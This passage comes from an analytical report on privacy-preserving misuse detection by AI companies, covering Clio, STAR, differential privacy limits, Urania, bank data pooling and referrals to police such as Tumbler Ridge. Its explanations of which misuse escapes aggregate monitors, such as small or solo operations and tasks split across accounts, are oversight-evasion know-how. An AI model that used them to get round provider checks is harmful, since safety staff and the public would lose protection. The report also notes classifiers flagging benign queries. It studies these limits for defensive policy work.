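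Shamir's method allows unequal weights, which might help with serious cases. In his example, signing a company's cheque takes three shares. Ordinary executives hold one share each, vice-presidents two and the president three, so the president can sign alone. With a threshold of two shares, AI companies could give a suspicion about biological weapons two shares, so that it went to the reviewer at once, together with any lesser suspicion that another company had filed about the same person. The danger is that companies might come to see every suspicion they file as severe, and a single report would then always be enough for disclosure.

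False reports are the opposite problem. With a threshold of two, anyone who can file a report can force open any other single report about the same person. A company that wants to know whether a rival suspects a certain customer could file an invented suspicion and see whether the reviewer calls. On Callisto, an accuser could ask a friend to file a second report, perhaps in good faith, to get a true one opened. With a threshold of three, a cheat needs two helpers, and WhoToo's tracing discourages those who fear exposure. Neither measure stops someone who can create accounts freely, so the escrow depends on checking who its accusers are, which is easier with four known companies than with every student in the country.

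Companies may duplicate each other's reports in good faith more often than they lie. The members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange warnings. If A tells B about a suspicious account and both then report it, they meet the threshold with only one piece of evidence. The same happens if a newspaper article or a police enquiry reaches all four companies in the same week. Cryptography can't detect this, because the deposits are genuine and come from different companies. Each company would have to state in its note where its suspicion came from, and the reviewer would have to close the file again if both notes led back to the same tip.

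## Clio and private statistics: looking for unknown patterns in aggregate

Aggregate tools sort large numbers of conversations into groups and show staff what each group is about. A new kind of misuse may turn up as an unfamiliar group, even if nobody has found a particular account suspicious. An escrow can also hold a note about behaviour that fits no category, but only after somebody suspects a particular account. Anthropic announced Clio, the best documented of these aggregate tools, in December 2024 and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

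### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how the system gets from raw conversations to a list of topics.

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places, contact details and other proper nouns.
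2. Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A standard algorithm called k-means divides the summaries into *k* groups. It places *k* centres among them and assigns each summary to the nearest centre.
4. The software drops any group that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A larger model reads 50 summaries from each group, along with 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
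6. A model rates each description for privacy and removes any that could identify a person or a small organisation.

Analysts see only the descriptions and the size of each group. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, nearly all of it for the summaries.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations covering 20 known topics, Clio put 94% under the right topic. With 18 harmful topics the figure was 84%, probably in part because Claude was evasive about them. People who compared 200 real conversations with their summaries judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations about several subjects, where the summary left out some requests. The summaries usually kept the most harmful requests, which helps detect obvious misuse but not an innocent-looking request that is one part of a divided task.

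A rating model checked the privacy of 5,000 real conversations at each stage. About 10% of the originals could identify a person or a small group, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio and recovered the patient's illness from up to 65% of synthetic medical chats, with nearly 100% precision. With Claude models and 100,000 chats, they still recovered it from 2%.

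Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from data the company was about to release, and failed. Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit doesn't rule out their attack.

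### The misuse it found

Anthropic's staff used Clio to find a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts turned out to be an automated spam network, and Anthropic banned them. It also banned a set of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

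These cases are weaker evidence for private monitoring than they seem. According to Tamkin and colleagues, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check when it uses Clio for safety work, and a few authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts. The privacy-protecting version might have shown the spam network as a large, slightly odd topic, but nobody could have identified the accounts to ban from that alone. Anthropic also excludes trusted customers with zero data retention.

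The misuse was not very novel either, since spam, explicit role-play and reselling all broke existing rules. Clio added the connection between accounts. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unpredicted harms, both after giving Claude control of a computer and before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign material, which its rules already banned.

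Clio's more original use was to check other detectors. Tamkin and colleagues compared the safety classifiers' flags with a separate model's rating of how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, questions about network programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They also missed many translations of explicit material.

The minimum group size makes the private version poor at finding small operations. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations and a run samples 250,000 out of 10 million. A fraud would need about 2,000 conversations for the sample to include 50 of them on average, and Clio would still have to put all 50 in one group. Anthropic does not publish the number of groups it uses, because an attacker could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

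### Aggregate tools in 2026

The three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, used this tool in Anthropic's August 2026 pilot and received only descriptions and counts. When the results show misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its safety staff. It also shared most of these findings with the researchers, but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards.

The Imperial team linked one group to a popular open-source tool. The link did not identify anyone, but Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially in future studies, which will make small operations even harder to see.

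Anthropic also warns researchers against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. Claude tends to describe minor problems in strong terms, so it can label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data also produce different groups, so an analyst who sees an unfamiliar group can't tell from the label alone whether people are doing something new or the algorithm has divided the same conversations differently.

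OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have similar tools, according to Annamalai and colleagues. OpenAI's tool uses five classifiers to sort chats into fixed categories, with up to 333 categories per classifier. It publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. Fixed categories leak less private information than free-text descriptions, but they don't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has named yet.

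### Values that open when enough people report them

Anthropic applies Clio's minimum group size to conversations it already holds. In *STAR*, Davidson, Genereux and colleagues (2021) use secret sharing to enforce such a minimum on data the collector cannot read. Most of them worked at Brave, which makes a web browser.

Suppose the company wants to learn which web pages crash its browser, but should see a page's address only if at least 50 people report it. Each browser uses an oblivious function to turn the address into a curve, much as Callisto does with an accused person's phone number. The browser encrypts the address with a key hidden in the curve and sends it with one random point on the curve. Fifty reports of the same page give the company enough points to recover the key and read the address. Reports of the same page also carry the same tag, so the company can group them before it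 can read them.

In its developers' tests, STAR ran 1,773 times faster than the best earlier system and cost a twenty-fourth as much. Unlike Apple's image matching, it needs no list of values to look for, so it can reveal one that nobody expected. For example, a private chatbot's enclaves could report the web addresses that appear in conversations, and the address of a new phishing site would become readable once 50 users had received it.

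The values have to match exactly, though, and people describe the same fraud in many different words. A model could write a short label for each conversation, but it would have to choose identical words 50 times. A fixed set of labels would solve this, but it would have no label for unexpected kinds of misuse.

STAR guarantees *k*-anonymity, meaning that at least *k* people share every value the company can read. The guarantee does not cover what the company can learn from changes over time. If an address was unreadable yesterday and is readable today, and only one person sent a report in between, that person must have reported it.

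### A limit on finding one person

Differential privacy covers that case by making each person's data nearly irrelevant to the result. The definition compares two datasets, *x* and *x*′, that differ only in one user's data. A randomised system *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

If ε and δ are both zero, the user's data has no effect on the result. At ε = 1, the data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. δ is a small allowance for results that exceed this limit, and should be much smaller than one divided by the number of users.

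The same definition limits detection. Let *x* include the chats of a man planning a fraud, and let *x*′ be the same data with an innocent person's chats in place of his. Let *E* be all the results that would lead the provider to flag his account. Under *x*′ the flag would be a mistake, so its probability is the false-alarm rate, *f*. Under *x* its probability is the detection rate, *d*. The definition therefore gives

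*d* ≤ e^ε × *f* + δ.

With ε = 1, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 and a negligible δ, the provider has at most a 0.027% chance of catching a given misuser. In a service with a million users, 100 of whom are misusers, it would flag about 100 innocent people and have less than a 3% chance of flagging any misusers. A better classifier would not help, because the limit applies to anything inferred from the published result. To catch 90% of misusers with the same false-alarm rate, ε would have to be at least 9.1, and any one person's data could then make a result 9,000 times as likely.

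Publishing repeatedly also weakens the privacy guarantee. If a provider releases statistics every week at ε = 1, the combined guarantee after ten weeks is only ε = 10, which no longer rules out finding one person.

### Coordinated accounts

The guarantee covers one user at a time, so a group is easier to detect. If the data of five coordinated accounts were replaced with innocent data one by one, each replacement would change the chance of an alarm by a factor of at most e^ε, and all five together by at most e^(5ε). With the same ε and false-alarm rate as before, the chance of detecting the group is at most about 1.5%.

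A simple counter comes close to this limit. It counts the accounts that show some behaviour and adds noise from the Laplace distribution, in which large values are exponentially rarer than small ones. At ε = 1, noise alone exceeds 8.5 about once in 10,000 counts, so the counter raises an alarm when the noisy count is above 8.5. The table assumes that no innocent account behaves the same way.

| Coordinated accounts | Highest possible chance of detection | Chance with the noisy counter |
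|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 30% | 30% |
| 9 | 81% | 69% |
| 10 | No limit | 89% |
| 15 | No limit | 99.9% |

Differential privacy thus hinders the search for campaigns less than one might expect. Searching for unknown patterns requires only a slightly higher threshold, to offset the greater number of chances for a false alarm. If the provider counts a million topics and each account contributes to only one, a threshold of about 18 accounts keeps the chance of any false alarm to 1 in 100. A campaign as large as the one that used 24,000 accounts to copy Claude would easily exceed that threshold if its requests shared a topic that few other people asked about.

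Normal variation in innocent use often hides misuse more than the noise added for privacy does. If about 10,000 people ask about something every week, the number will vary by around 100 from chance alone, so ten extra accounts won't stand out even in exact figures.

An alarm also does not identify the accounts involved. If only one of ten coordinated accounts has its data replaced, the original limit applies again, so the provider can flag that account at most 2.7 times as often as it would flag an innocent one in the same position. The statistics can show that a new fraud exists once enough people are committing it, but the provider has to go back to individual records to find those people. A person acting alone stays hidden in the statistics, because the mathematical guarantee that protects one person's data also hides one person's misuse.

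### Google's private summaries

Google has built a system of this kind for data from people's phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a language model inside a secure enclave reads the data and answers a developer's question about each item, such as what its topic is. The system then adds up the answers and releases only differentially private counts. Google uses it for Recorder, an app that records and transcribes speech on its Pixel phones.

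Slides from a June 2026 USENIX conference give ε = 1 per user for discovering new labels, so the 0.03% limit applies to anyone trying to find a particular misuser from one such release. The system also ran only a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on ordinary processors, in batches of up to about 100,000 items. Limited speed and memory made it hard to use models with more than 20 billion parameters, which might recognise unusual requests better.

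Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, from May 2026, extends private statistics to safety classifiers on Android phones. Developers can learn which threats the classifiers catch without users' content leaving the phones. This gives operators at least some idea of how a classifier is performing, even when nobody can inspect it.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), another Google system, is closer to Clio. It keeps the same general approach but adds noise wherever information about a conversation could reach the output. The algorithm that places the group centres is differentially private, and so is the count that decides whether a group is large enough. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword totals. Another model writes the group's description from the top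 keywords without access to any conversations, so its output can't weaken the privacy guarantee.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio it also recovered. Each ε total in the table is the sum of the values for the centres, sizes, keyword totals and keyword list. The last column applies the detection limit to a single conversation, where a false alarm means the output would have raised the same suspicion without that conversation.

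| Total ε | Topics recovered | Highest possible chance of detecting one conversation, with false alarms at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 27% | 30% |
| 14 | 46% | No limit |
| 17 | 72% | No limit |
| No added noise | 91% | No limit |

At ε = 17, the formal privacy guarantee for a single conversation is very weak, yet Urania still loses a fifth of the topics it finds without noise. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the private version of k-means, which produced about 3,700 groups at the weakest privacy setting and 300 at the strongest, and placed some centres where there were no conversations. The noisy counter needs only 10 or 20 accounts because what it counts is chosen in advance, whereas Urania must first discover the topics under noise.

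A language model preferred Urania's remaining summaries over those from the simplified Clio in 62% to 70% of comparisons. An analyst could therefore be satisfied with the output without realising that most of the topics were missing. Liu and colleagues could not determine which kinds of topic Urania loses, though rare ones seem most likely to be lost.

The keyword list also makes novel misuse harder to find. If criminals invent a fraud around a new payment app whose name is not among the 200 keywords, the description may mention only "finance" and "mobile". A private method can build the list from the conversations themselves, but a new word must appear in enough of them to be included.

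Urania protects single conversations, so its privacy guarantee is ten times weaker for a user with ten conversations. Urania still protects privacy better than Clio in the test with medical chats. At ε = 25, the precision of the recovered illnesses fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the model, because Urania sometimes put a random illness in the description. At ε = 50, precision was between 58% and 100%. Annamalai and colleagues chose these weak privacy settings for comparison and say that real systems rarely use them.

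*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes how Google has since applied Urania to real conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana model to create or edit images. Researchers are also working on better methods. *SHIP* (2026) points out that most earlier methods count each attribute of a conversation separately. Such a method might report how many conversations concern pharmacies and how many ask for fake letters, but not how many do both, which an investigator would want to know.

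### Privacy for everyone except confirmed targets

The detection limit follows from protecting everybody equally. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) drops that requirement. It divides the population into protected people, who keep a guarantee like differential privacy, and targets, such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease, who do not. The searcher doesn't know who belongs to which group, but can find out by investigating a person. Each investigation takes substantial resources, so the searcher can carry out only a limited number.

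The private data in their model is who has contact with whom. The guarantee compares two networks that have the same targets and differ only in one protected person's contacts. The definition no longer covers replacing a target with an innocent person, so the detection limit does not apply to targets.

The search starts from one known target and investigates that person's contacts. Whenever it confirms another target, it investigates their contacts too, until all the remaining contacts of confirmed targets are innocent. To find targets elsewhere in the network, it scores each remaining person by their closeness to the known targets, for example by how many contacts they share. It adds noise to the scores and investigates people in the resulting order.

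The noise only needs to hide what one protected person could change. If the score is the number of people who know both the candidate and a confirmed target, one protected person can change it by at most 1. At ε = 1 the noise is then usually small, so a candidate with 20 such contacts almost always ranks above one with three. In experiments on two large social networks, Kearns and colleagues found almost as many targets with the noise as without it.

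This kind of search could work well against AI misuse once a provider has confirmed one account in a campaign. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods, so a search could follow those links from one account to the next. The published list of banned accounts would reveal little about any innocent customer's connections.

But that guarantee covers only what outsiders can learn from the list. Kearns and colleagues assume that the searcher can already see the whole network, so their method does not divide information between parties. An investigation at an AI company would also usually involve reading someone's conversations, and an innocent customer who shares a card with a suspect might mind this far more than anything the list could reveal.

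The method is much less useful when the targets are unknown, because its scores measure closeness to a confirmed account. If 100 of a million users are misusers and staff investigate 1,000 people at random, they should expect to find one misuser in every ten such searches. Differentially private statistics can reveal a campaign but not identify its members, so the starting account would have to come from a victim, the police or another company. Even then, a misuser working alone may have no links to any known misuser, and the search would reach that person only by luck.

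Kearns and colleagues also assume that an investigation gives the right answer. A medical test for a known disease usually does, but a reviewer may not be able to tell a thief from a security consultant. If the misuse is of a new kind, the reviewer may see nothing wrong and classify the misuser as a protected person.

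## Banks that pool payment data to find money laundering

Money launderers spread payments over many banks so that no single bank sees enough to become suspicious, and an AI user can spread requests over providers in the same way. Banks acting separately spend about $274 billion a year on compliance, yet authorities seize less than 1% of the money laundered, according to estimates in *Project Aurora* (2023), a report from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Researchers have measured how much more laundering banks find when they analyse their data together.

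### Project Aurora

Real payment data are sensitive and hard to obtain, so BIS generated artificial payments among 155,250 people and businesses. The payments covered two months and involved 29 financial institutions in six countries. Each record had only the fields that most payment systems share, such as who paid whom, how much, when and by what method.

BIS then hid laundering schemes among the payments. In a layering scheme, money leaves one account, fans out through several layers of accounts in different banks and countries, and comes together in a final account. At each step, the owners of the accounts in between take a small cut. Other schemes used smurfing, in which launderers split cash into deposits small enough to avoid a reporting threshold.

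The BIS ran the same detectors on one bank's data, on all payments in one country, and on all payments across six countries. Using only one bank's data, fixed rules like those banks commonly use found at most 25% of the launderers. Machine learning on the same data found more than twice as many and raised 40% fewer false alarms. Much of the improvement therefore came from better software, without any data sharing.

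Pooling payment data improved detection, but mainly for models that could use the links between accounts. The best was a graph neural network, which learns from the pattern of who pays whom. It found about 80% of launderers when given every country's payments. Two simpler models found only slightly more launderers with that data than with a single bank's.

To protect the pooled data, BIS first tried to do all the analysis on encrypted payments with homomorphic encryption, but the encrypted data proved too large. It settled for encrypting identifiers such as account numbers and adding random noise to the rest of the payment data before the data left the bank (local differential privacy).

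BIS also tested federated learning, in which banks train a shared model without sending their payment data anywhere. For example, training on bank A's data might add 0.4 to the weight the model gives to money leaving an account within an hour, and training on bank B's data might add 0.2. A central server averages the two changes and sends both banks a model with 0.3 added to that weight. The changes can leak information about the payments, so BIS suggests hiding them with secure computation. The banks could add them up with secret shares, as in the example of three providers' counts.

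| Arrangement | Launderers found | False alarms, for every 100 from rules at single banks |
|---|---|---|
| Single banks, rules | Up to 25% | 100 |
| Single banks, machine learning | Over 50% | 60 |
| One international pool, unprotected | About 80% | Under 25 |
| One international pool, protected | About 75% | About 20 |
| Protected national pools, joined by federated learning | About 70% | Under 25 |
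| Protected national pools | About 60% | 20 to 25 |
| Federated learning among banks, no pool | A little under 70% | 60 |

Privacy protection lowered the international pool's detection rate by only about five percentage points. Keeping all payments inside the banks hurt performance more. Federated learning without a pool produced as many false alarms as machine learning at single banks, and its detection rate is uncertain because the report's summary gives it as only twice that of the rules, or about 50%. The banks had shared what a launderer's account tends to look like, but no bank could see where the money went next, so the detectors found individual launderers but often missed the connections between them.

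Suppose 95 of every 100 alerts at a bank are false, a rate that some industry reports give. If the gains from the protected international pool carried over exactly, the bank would get 15 true alerts and 19 false ones instead of five and 95. But Aurora made detection easier than it would be in practice, because every bank recorded its data in the same way, with nothing missing, and the launderers never changed their methods. BIS called for trials with real payments, and in July 2025 it still listed a second phase with that aim as under way.

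### A smaller gain from pooling

BIS's *Project Hertha*, a joint study with the Bank of England from June 2025, was a cleaner test of the effect of sharing, because both sides of the comparison used the same type of machine learning. It simulated a year of payments in one country, with 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and eight banks. Each bank had detailed data on its own customers, including their cash and card use. The operator of the payment system saw transfers between all the banks, but only the time, amount, purpose and pseudonyms for the payer and payee.

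The operator gave every account a risk score and sent it to the account's bank, which used it as an extra input to its own detector. No bank saw another bank's customer data, and the operator received no private data about customers.

| Laundering patterns | Banks alone | Operator alone | Banks using the operator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven patterns included in training | 52% | 48% | 57% |
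| Three patterns left out of training | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All ten | 44% | 39% | 49% |

These figures are the shares of illicit accounts found when each arrangement flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts. Since the number of flags was fixed, each extra illicit account found meant one fewer false alarm. With sharing, banks found 12% more illicit accounts overall, a much smaller gain than Aurora's headline figures suggest. In Aurora, a bank working alone had only the few fields common to all payment systems. Hertha's banks had much more information about their own customers, so they gained less from sharing.

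The operator's scores helped most with schemes that ran through many accounts at several banks, and much less with schemes that used few accounts and mixed transfers with cash, which the operator could not see. Banks also did worse if they trusted the operator's scores over their own.

The 26% gain on three patterns left out of training is encouraging for detecting novel misuse, but the patterns were not very new. One had the same network shape as a pattern in the training data, with different warning signs such as a new account. All three involved moving money in ways experts had already described.

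A better detector again improved results more than sharing did. BIS scored detectors from 0 to 1 on how well they ranked illicit accounts above innocent ones. On patterns the detector had not been trained on, sharing raised the score from 0.12 to 0.15, and replacing the detector with a newer deep learning model raised it to 0.24. BIS says practitioners consider anything above 0.30 high for this kind of task.

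### A contest for private detection

In Hertha, the operator and the banks held different facts about the same accounts. A contest run by the British and American governments in 2022 and 2023 asked engineers to detect suspicious payments in similarly divided data. DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge* describes one set of artificial records like those of SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, and another like those of its partner banks. Entrants had to spot suspicious payments, such as those with an unusual amount, currency or pair of countries.

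The U.S. and UK governments wanted both the inputs and the results protected, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *PETs Prize Challenges Financial Crime Prevention Technical Brief* (2022). The first phase of the challenges, which also had a track on forecasting infections in a pandemic, produced 12 winning papers from 76 entries, according to NSF's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges*.

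In the finals, the University of Cambridge shared first place on the British side with STARLIT, a team from the company Privitar, University College London and Cardiff University (UKRI, *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges winners*). A team from TU Delft won a second prize with what the university calls the most effective model for detecting fraud (TU Delft, *Paving the way for secure and private financial crime detection*, 2023). The judges presumably weighed privacy as well as detection. The announcements rank the teams without giving detection scores, so the contest is evidence that such systems can be built, but it doesn't improve estimates of how much pooling helps.

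### Singapore and the Netherlands

Singapore's banks share information about real customers on COSMIC, a platform that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) launched on 1 April 2024 with six large commercial banks. COSMIC hides little from the bank that receives the information, but it protects customers by allowing a bank to share their information only if they show certain "objectively-defined indicators of suspicion" (launch release carried by The Asian Banker, 2024). It also covers only misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, and funding for weapons of mass destruction (Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*).

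In its first year, COSMIC led banks to close more than 1,150 suspicious accounts and uncovered two suspicious networks, according to *S’pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* (Sun, 2026). That is about 190 accounts per bank. Closing an account does not prove that its owner was laundering money, and the total doesn't show how many honest businesses lost their accounts.

Fintech News Singapore reported in August 2026 that MAS plans to include more banks and cover more kinds of crime within two years, while trying to avoid "undue de-risking", which means dropping customers merely because they might be risky.

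Five Dutch banks founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in 2020 to analyse their business customers' payments together, without requiring prior suspicion and with pseudonyms in place of names. They needed a clearer legal basis to go further, and the government proposed a law to provide it. In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority objected that the law would allow mass surveillance of people's bank accounts. In 2024 the European Union adopted new money laundering rules, which will apply from July 2027, that limit this kind of sharing largely to higher-risk customers, and the banks wound down their joint monitoring. By 2025 the Netherlands no longer had a working pool from which to measure results.

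COSMIC's rule protects most customers, but it excludes many of the cases where pooling should help most. If a launderer divides the money so well that none of the six banks sees a warning sign, no bank is allowed to start sharing. TMNL could in principle have found such a scheme, but only by examining everyone else's payments too. Pseudonyms did not remove the legal problem, and they would not remove it for AI companies matching accounts either.

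Singapore is moving towards wider pooling. A pilot combines past transactions from five banks, with hashed account information and restricted access, according to GRC Report's *FATF Praises Singapore’s Financial Crime Framework as City-State Expands AI-Driven AML Defenses*. Zaidi (2026) reports in *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* that MAS will begin a study early in 2027 for an AI system that detects scams across the industry.

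Another option is to share only descriptions of crimes. In BIS's *Project Nadim*, still under way in November 2025, countries look for fraud patterns in their own data and share the patterns with each other. An AI company that recognised a new kind of misuse could similarly describe it to other companies without revealing any customer.

### Payments and prompts

| | Payments | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
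| Identity | The bank must verify it | Often an email address and a card, or a pseudonym from a customer |
| Content | A few standard fields | Free text of any length |
| Link between companies | A transfer identifies the accounts at both banks | Usually none |
| Duty to report suspicions | Yes | In the United States, only for apparent child sexual abuse material |
| Confirmed cases | Some, from investigations and courts | Few |

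The most serious difference is probably that AI companies have no transfer records linking their accounts to those at other companies. If ten launderers at ten banks pass money along a chain, they leave nine transfers, each recorded at both ends. An investigator who confirms that one account is involved can follow the money to the others. An AI user who copies an answer from one chatbot and pastes it into another leaves no record connecting the two accounts. A graph neural network would have to rely on shared payment cards and similar requests.

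Weak identity checks make AI misuse even harder to monitor. Launderers also use other people's accounts, so the verified name on a bank account may belong to someone who was paid to lend it. The money still has to pass through that account, but an AI user with ten false names has no similar constraint.

The closest AI equivalent to Hertha's payment operator is a gateway that forwards requests to several providers. It could score users by their overall activity and send each provider only the score. But users can go to the providers directly. The gateway would also have to interpret free text, whereas the payment operator needed only a few numbers and pseudonyms.

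Adding noise also works better for payments than for prompts. If a bank reports a $9,800 transfer as $9,650, the transfer still runs between the same two accounts, so analysts can still trace the money. The noise could hide smurfing (splitting a large sum into deposits below the reporting threshold) if it moved deposits across that threshold. Randomly changing the words of a prompt may destroy its meaning and still leave a name or an illness readable.

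Hertha's 12% improvement is therefore a poor forecast of what AI companies would gain by pooling data. They might gain more than banks because each company starts out knowing less about its users, but their data would lack the transfers between accounts that made pooled payment data useful. In the experiments on AI misuse split across accounts, comparing accounts helped, but all the accounts were with one provider.

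Confirmed cases may be more valuable to AI companies than pooled traffic. In Hertha, the payment operator's detector found 39% of illicit accounts when it could learn from past cases and 6% when it looked for anomalies without them. Adding the operator's scores to the banks' own detectors raised the share of illicit accounts the banks found by only five percentage points. The system also depended on banks telling the operator what their investigations had found. AI companies exchange warnings about suspects, but they seldom learn whether a suspicion was right.

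Even the reports that banks are legally required to file are of limited help to investigators. *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026), by FATF, the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, found that Singapore's financial intelligence unit used one common type of intelligence report to pass on 11% of the suspicion reports it received. Of those, 17% started an investigation, which is about 2% of all reports received. More than 80% of money laundering investigations began with complaints from victims of online fraud.

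## What governments and auditors get to see

Unlike banks, AI companies in the United States don't have to report most of the misuse they suspect. The authorities therefore mostly see what companies choose to send them, or what investigators already know enough to ask for.

### Routes to the authorities

| Route | What sets it off | What the authority receives |
|---|---|---|
| Report of child sexual abuse material (US) | The company learns of apparent material | A report, through NCMEC |
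| Emergency disclosure (US) | The company believes someone is in immediate danger | Whatever the company decides is relevant |
| Warrant or other legal order | Investigators have a suspect or an account | The stored records named in the order |
| Incident report under California or New York law | A very serious incident involving an advanced model | A description of the incident |
| European Commission inspection | The Commission decides to examine a model | Documents and access to the model |

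Courts have upheld the duty to report child abuse material partly because companies don't have to look for it. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, so it doesn't apply when a company searches voluntarily, but it might apply if the law required the search. De Mello Barreto points out that this may discourage companies from looking, since they have to report only what they find. A company that runs a chatbot in enclaves and hides the classifier's results from itself would have almost nothing to report.

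US communications law allows, but does not require, a company to give police the contents of messages without a warrant if it reasonably believes that someone faces immediate danger of death or serious physical injury.

Police can use a warrant to get logs only if someone still has them. If the customer holds the logs, police would probably have to serve the warrant on the customer, who may be the suspect.

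State incident laws cover much larger events. California's SB 53 has required reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require them within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 53 covers harm from misuse only when it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Nearly every fraud would fall below that threshold, and so would the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which eight people died and about 25 were injured according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

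Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. An evaluation can show how a model responds when someone asks it for help with a weapon, but it isn't designed to reveal who has been asking.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Staff decided to ban the account but not to contact the police. OpenAI's threshold for contacting them was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others (AJC's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026)), and the company said it had seen no credible or imminent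 planning.

The people making this decision had access to the text. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended reporting it, but OpenAI's leaders overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). British Columbia makes a similar allegation in a lawsuit against the company, but no court has tested the allegation yet.

Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that OpenAI argued related lawsuits belong in British Columbia because they involve local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Those institutions may have known things about the shooter that OpenAI did not, and they did not know what she had written to ChatGPT. This division may have mattered, because a message that falls short of "imminent and credible" might look different to an officer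 who knows whether its author has a gun.

The ban also made her harder to track. She opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed it. The company found the account only after her name became public, as its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting.

OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that it set the threshold high because frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. This account comes from *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a statement by Edelson, a law firm that is pressing OpenAI to disclose more. Suppose 2,000 users a year write about violence as alarmingly as she did, and two of them will attack somebody. A company that reports them all will send police to 1,998 people who would not have attacked anyone, but one that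 waits for a stated target and date may miss both attackers.

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referring users. They no longer have to mention a target, a means and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June under these criteria. But she dated the change to "several months" before her letter, which puts it before the shooting, and she does not mention anyone reviewing accounts that OpenAI had already banned. A company can apply a new threshold to old cases only if it still has the conversations.

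Between July and September 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement, or about two a day. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. To judge OpenAI's threshold for referral, an outsider would need to know how many referrals turned out to be justified and how many attackers OpenAI had reviewed but not referred. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing either number.

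Police who receive a referral may not see the whole conversation. In one case, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son, and the FBI told Brazil's government. The man spent 54 days in custody. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer denies his client's guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Such replies could show whether a sentence was a threat or a line in a story that the chatbot was helping to write.

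Other parts of government can see even less. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting, but British Columbia's government asked for the chat history and was refused, according to Weichel. The province's privacy commissioner asked for documents in February, opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September. OpenAI then challenged the order in court (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026)).

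### A warrant for one phone among 150,000

Sometimes police know what a suspect did but not who the suspect is. In the High Country Bandits case, the FBI obtained records of phones that had been near any of three banks during robberies there. The records covered about 150,000 users, and only one phone had been near all three. Its owner was one of the robbers. The FBI also received the phone numbers of all the other users, who had done nothing, and outsiders have no way of knowing what happened to those numbers.

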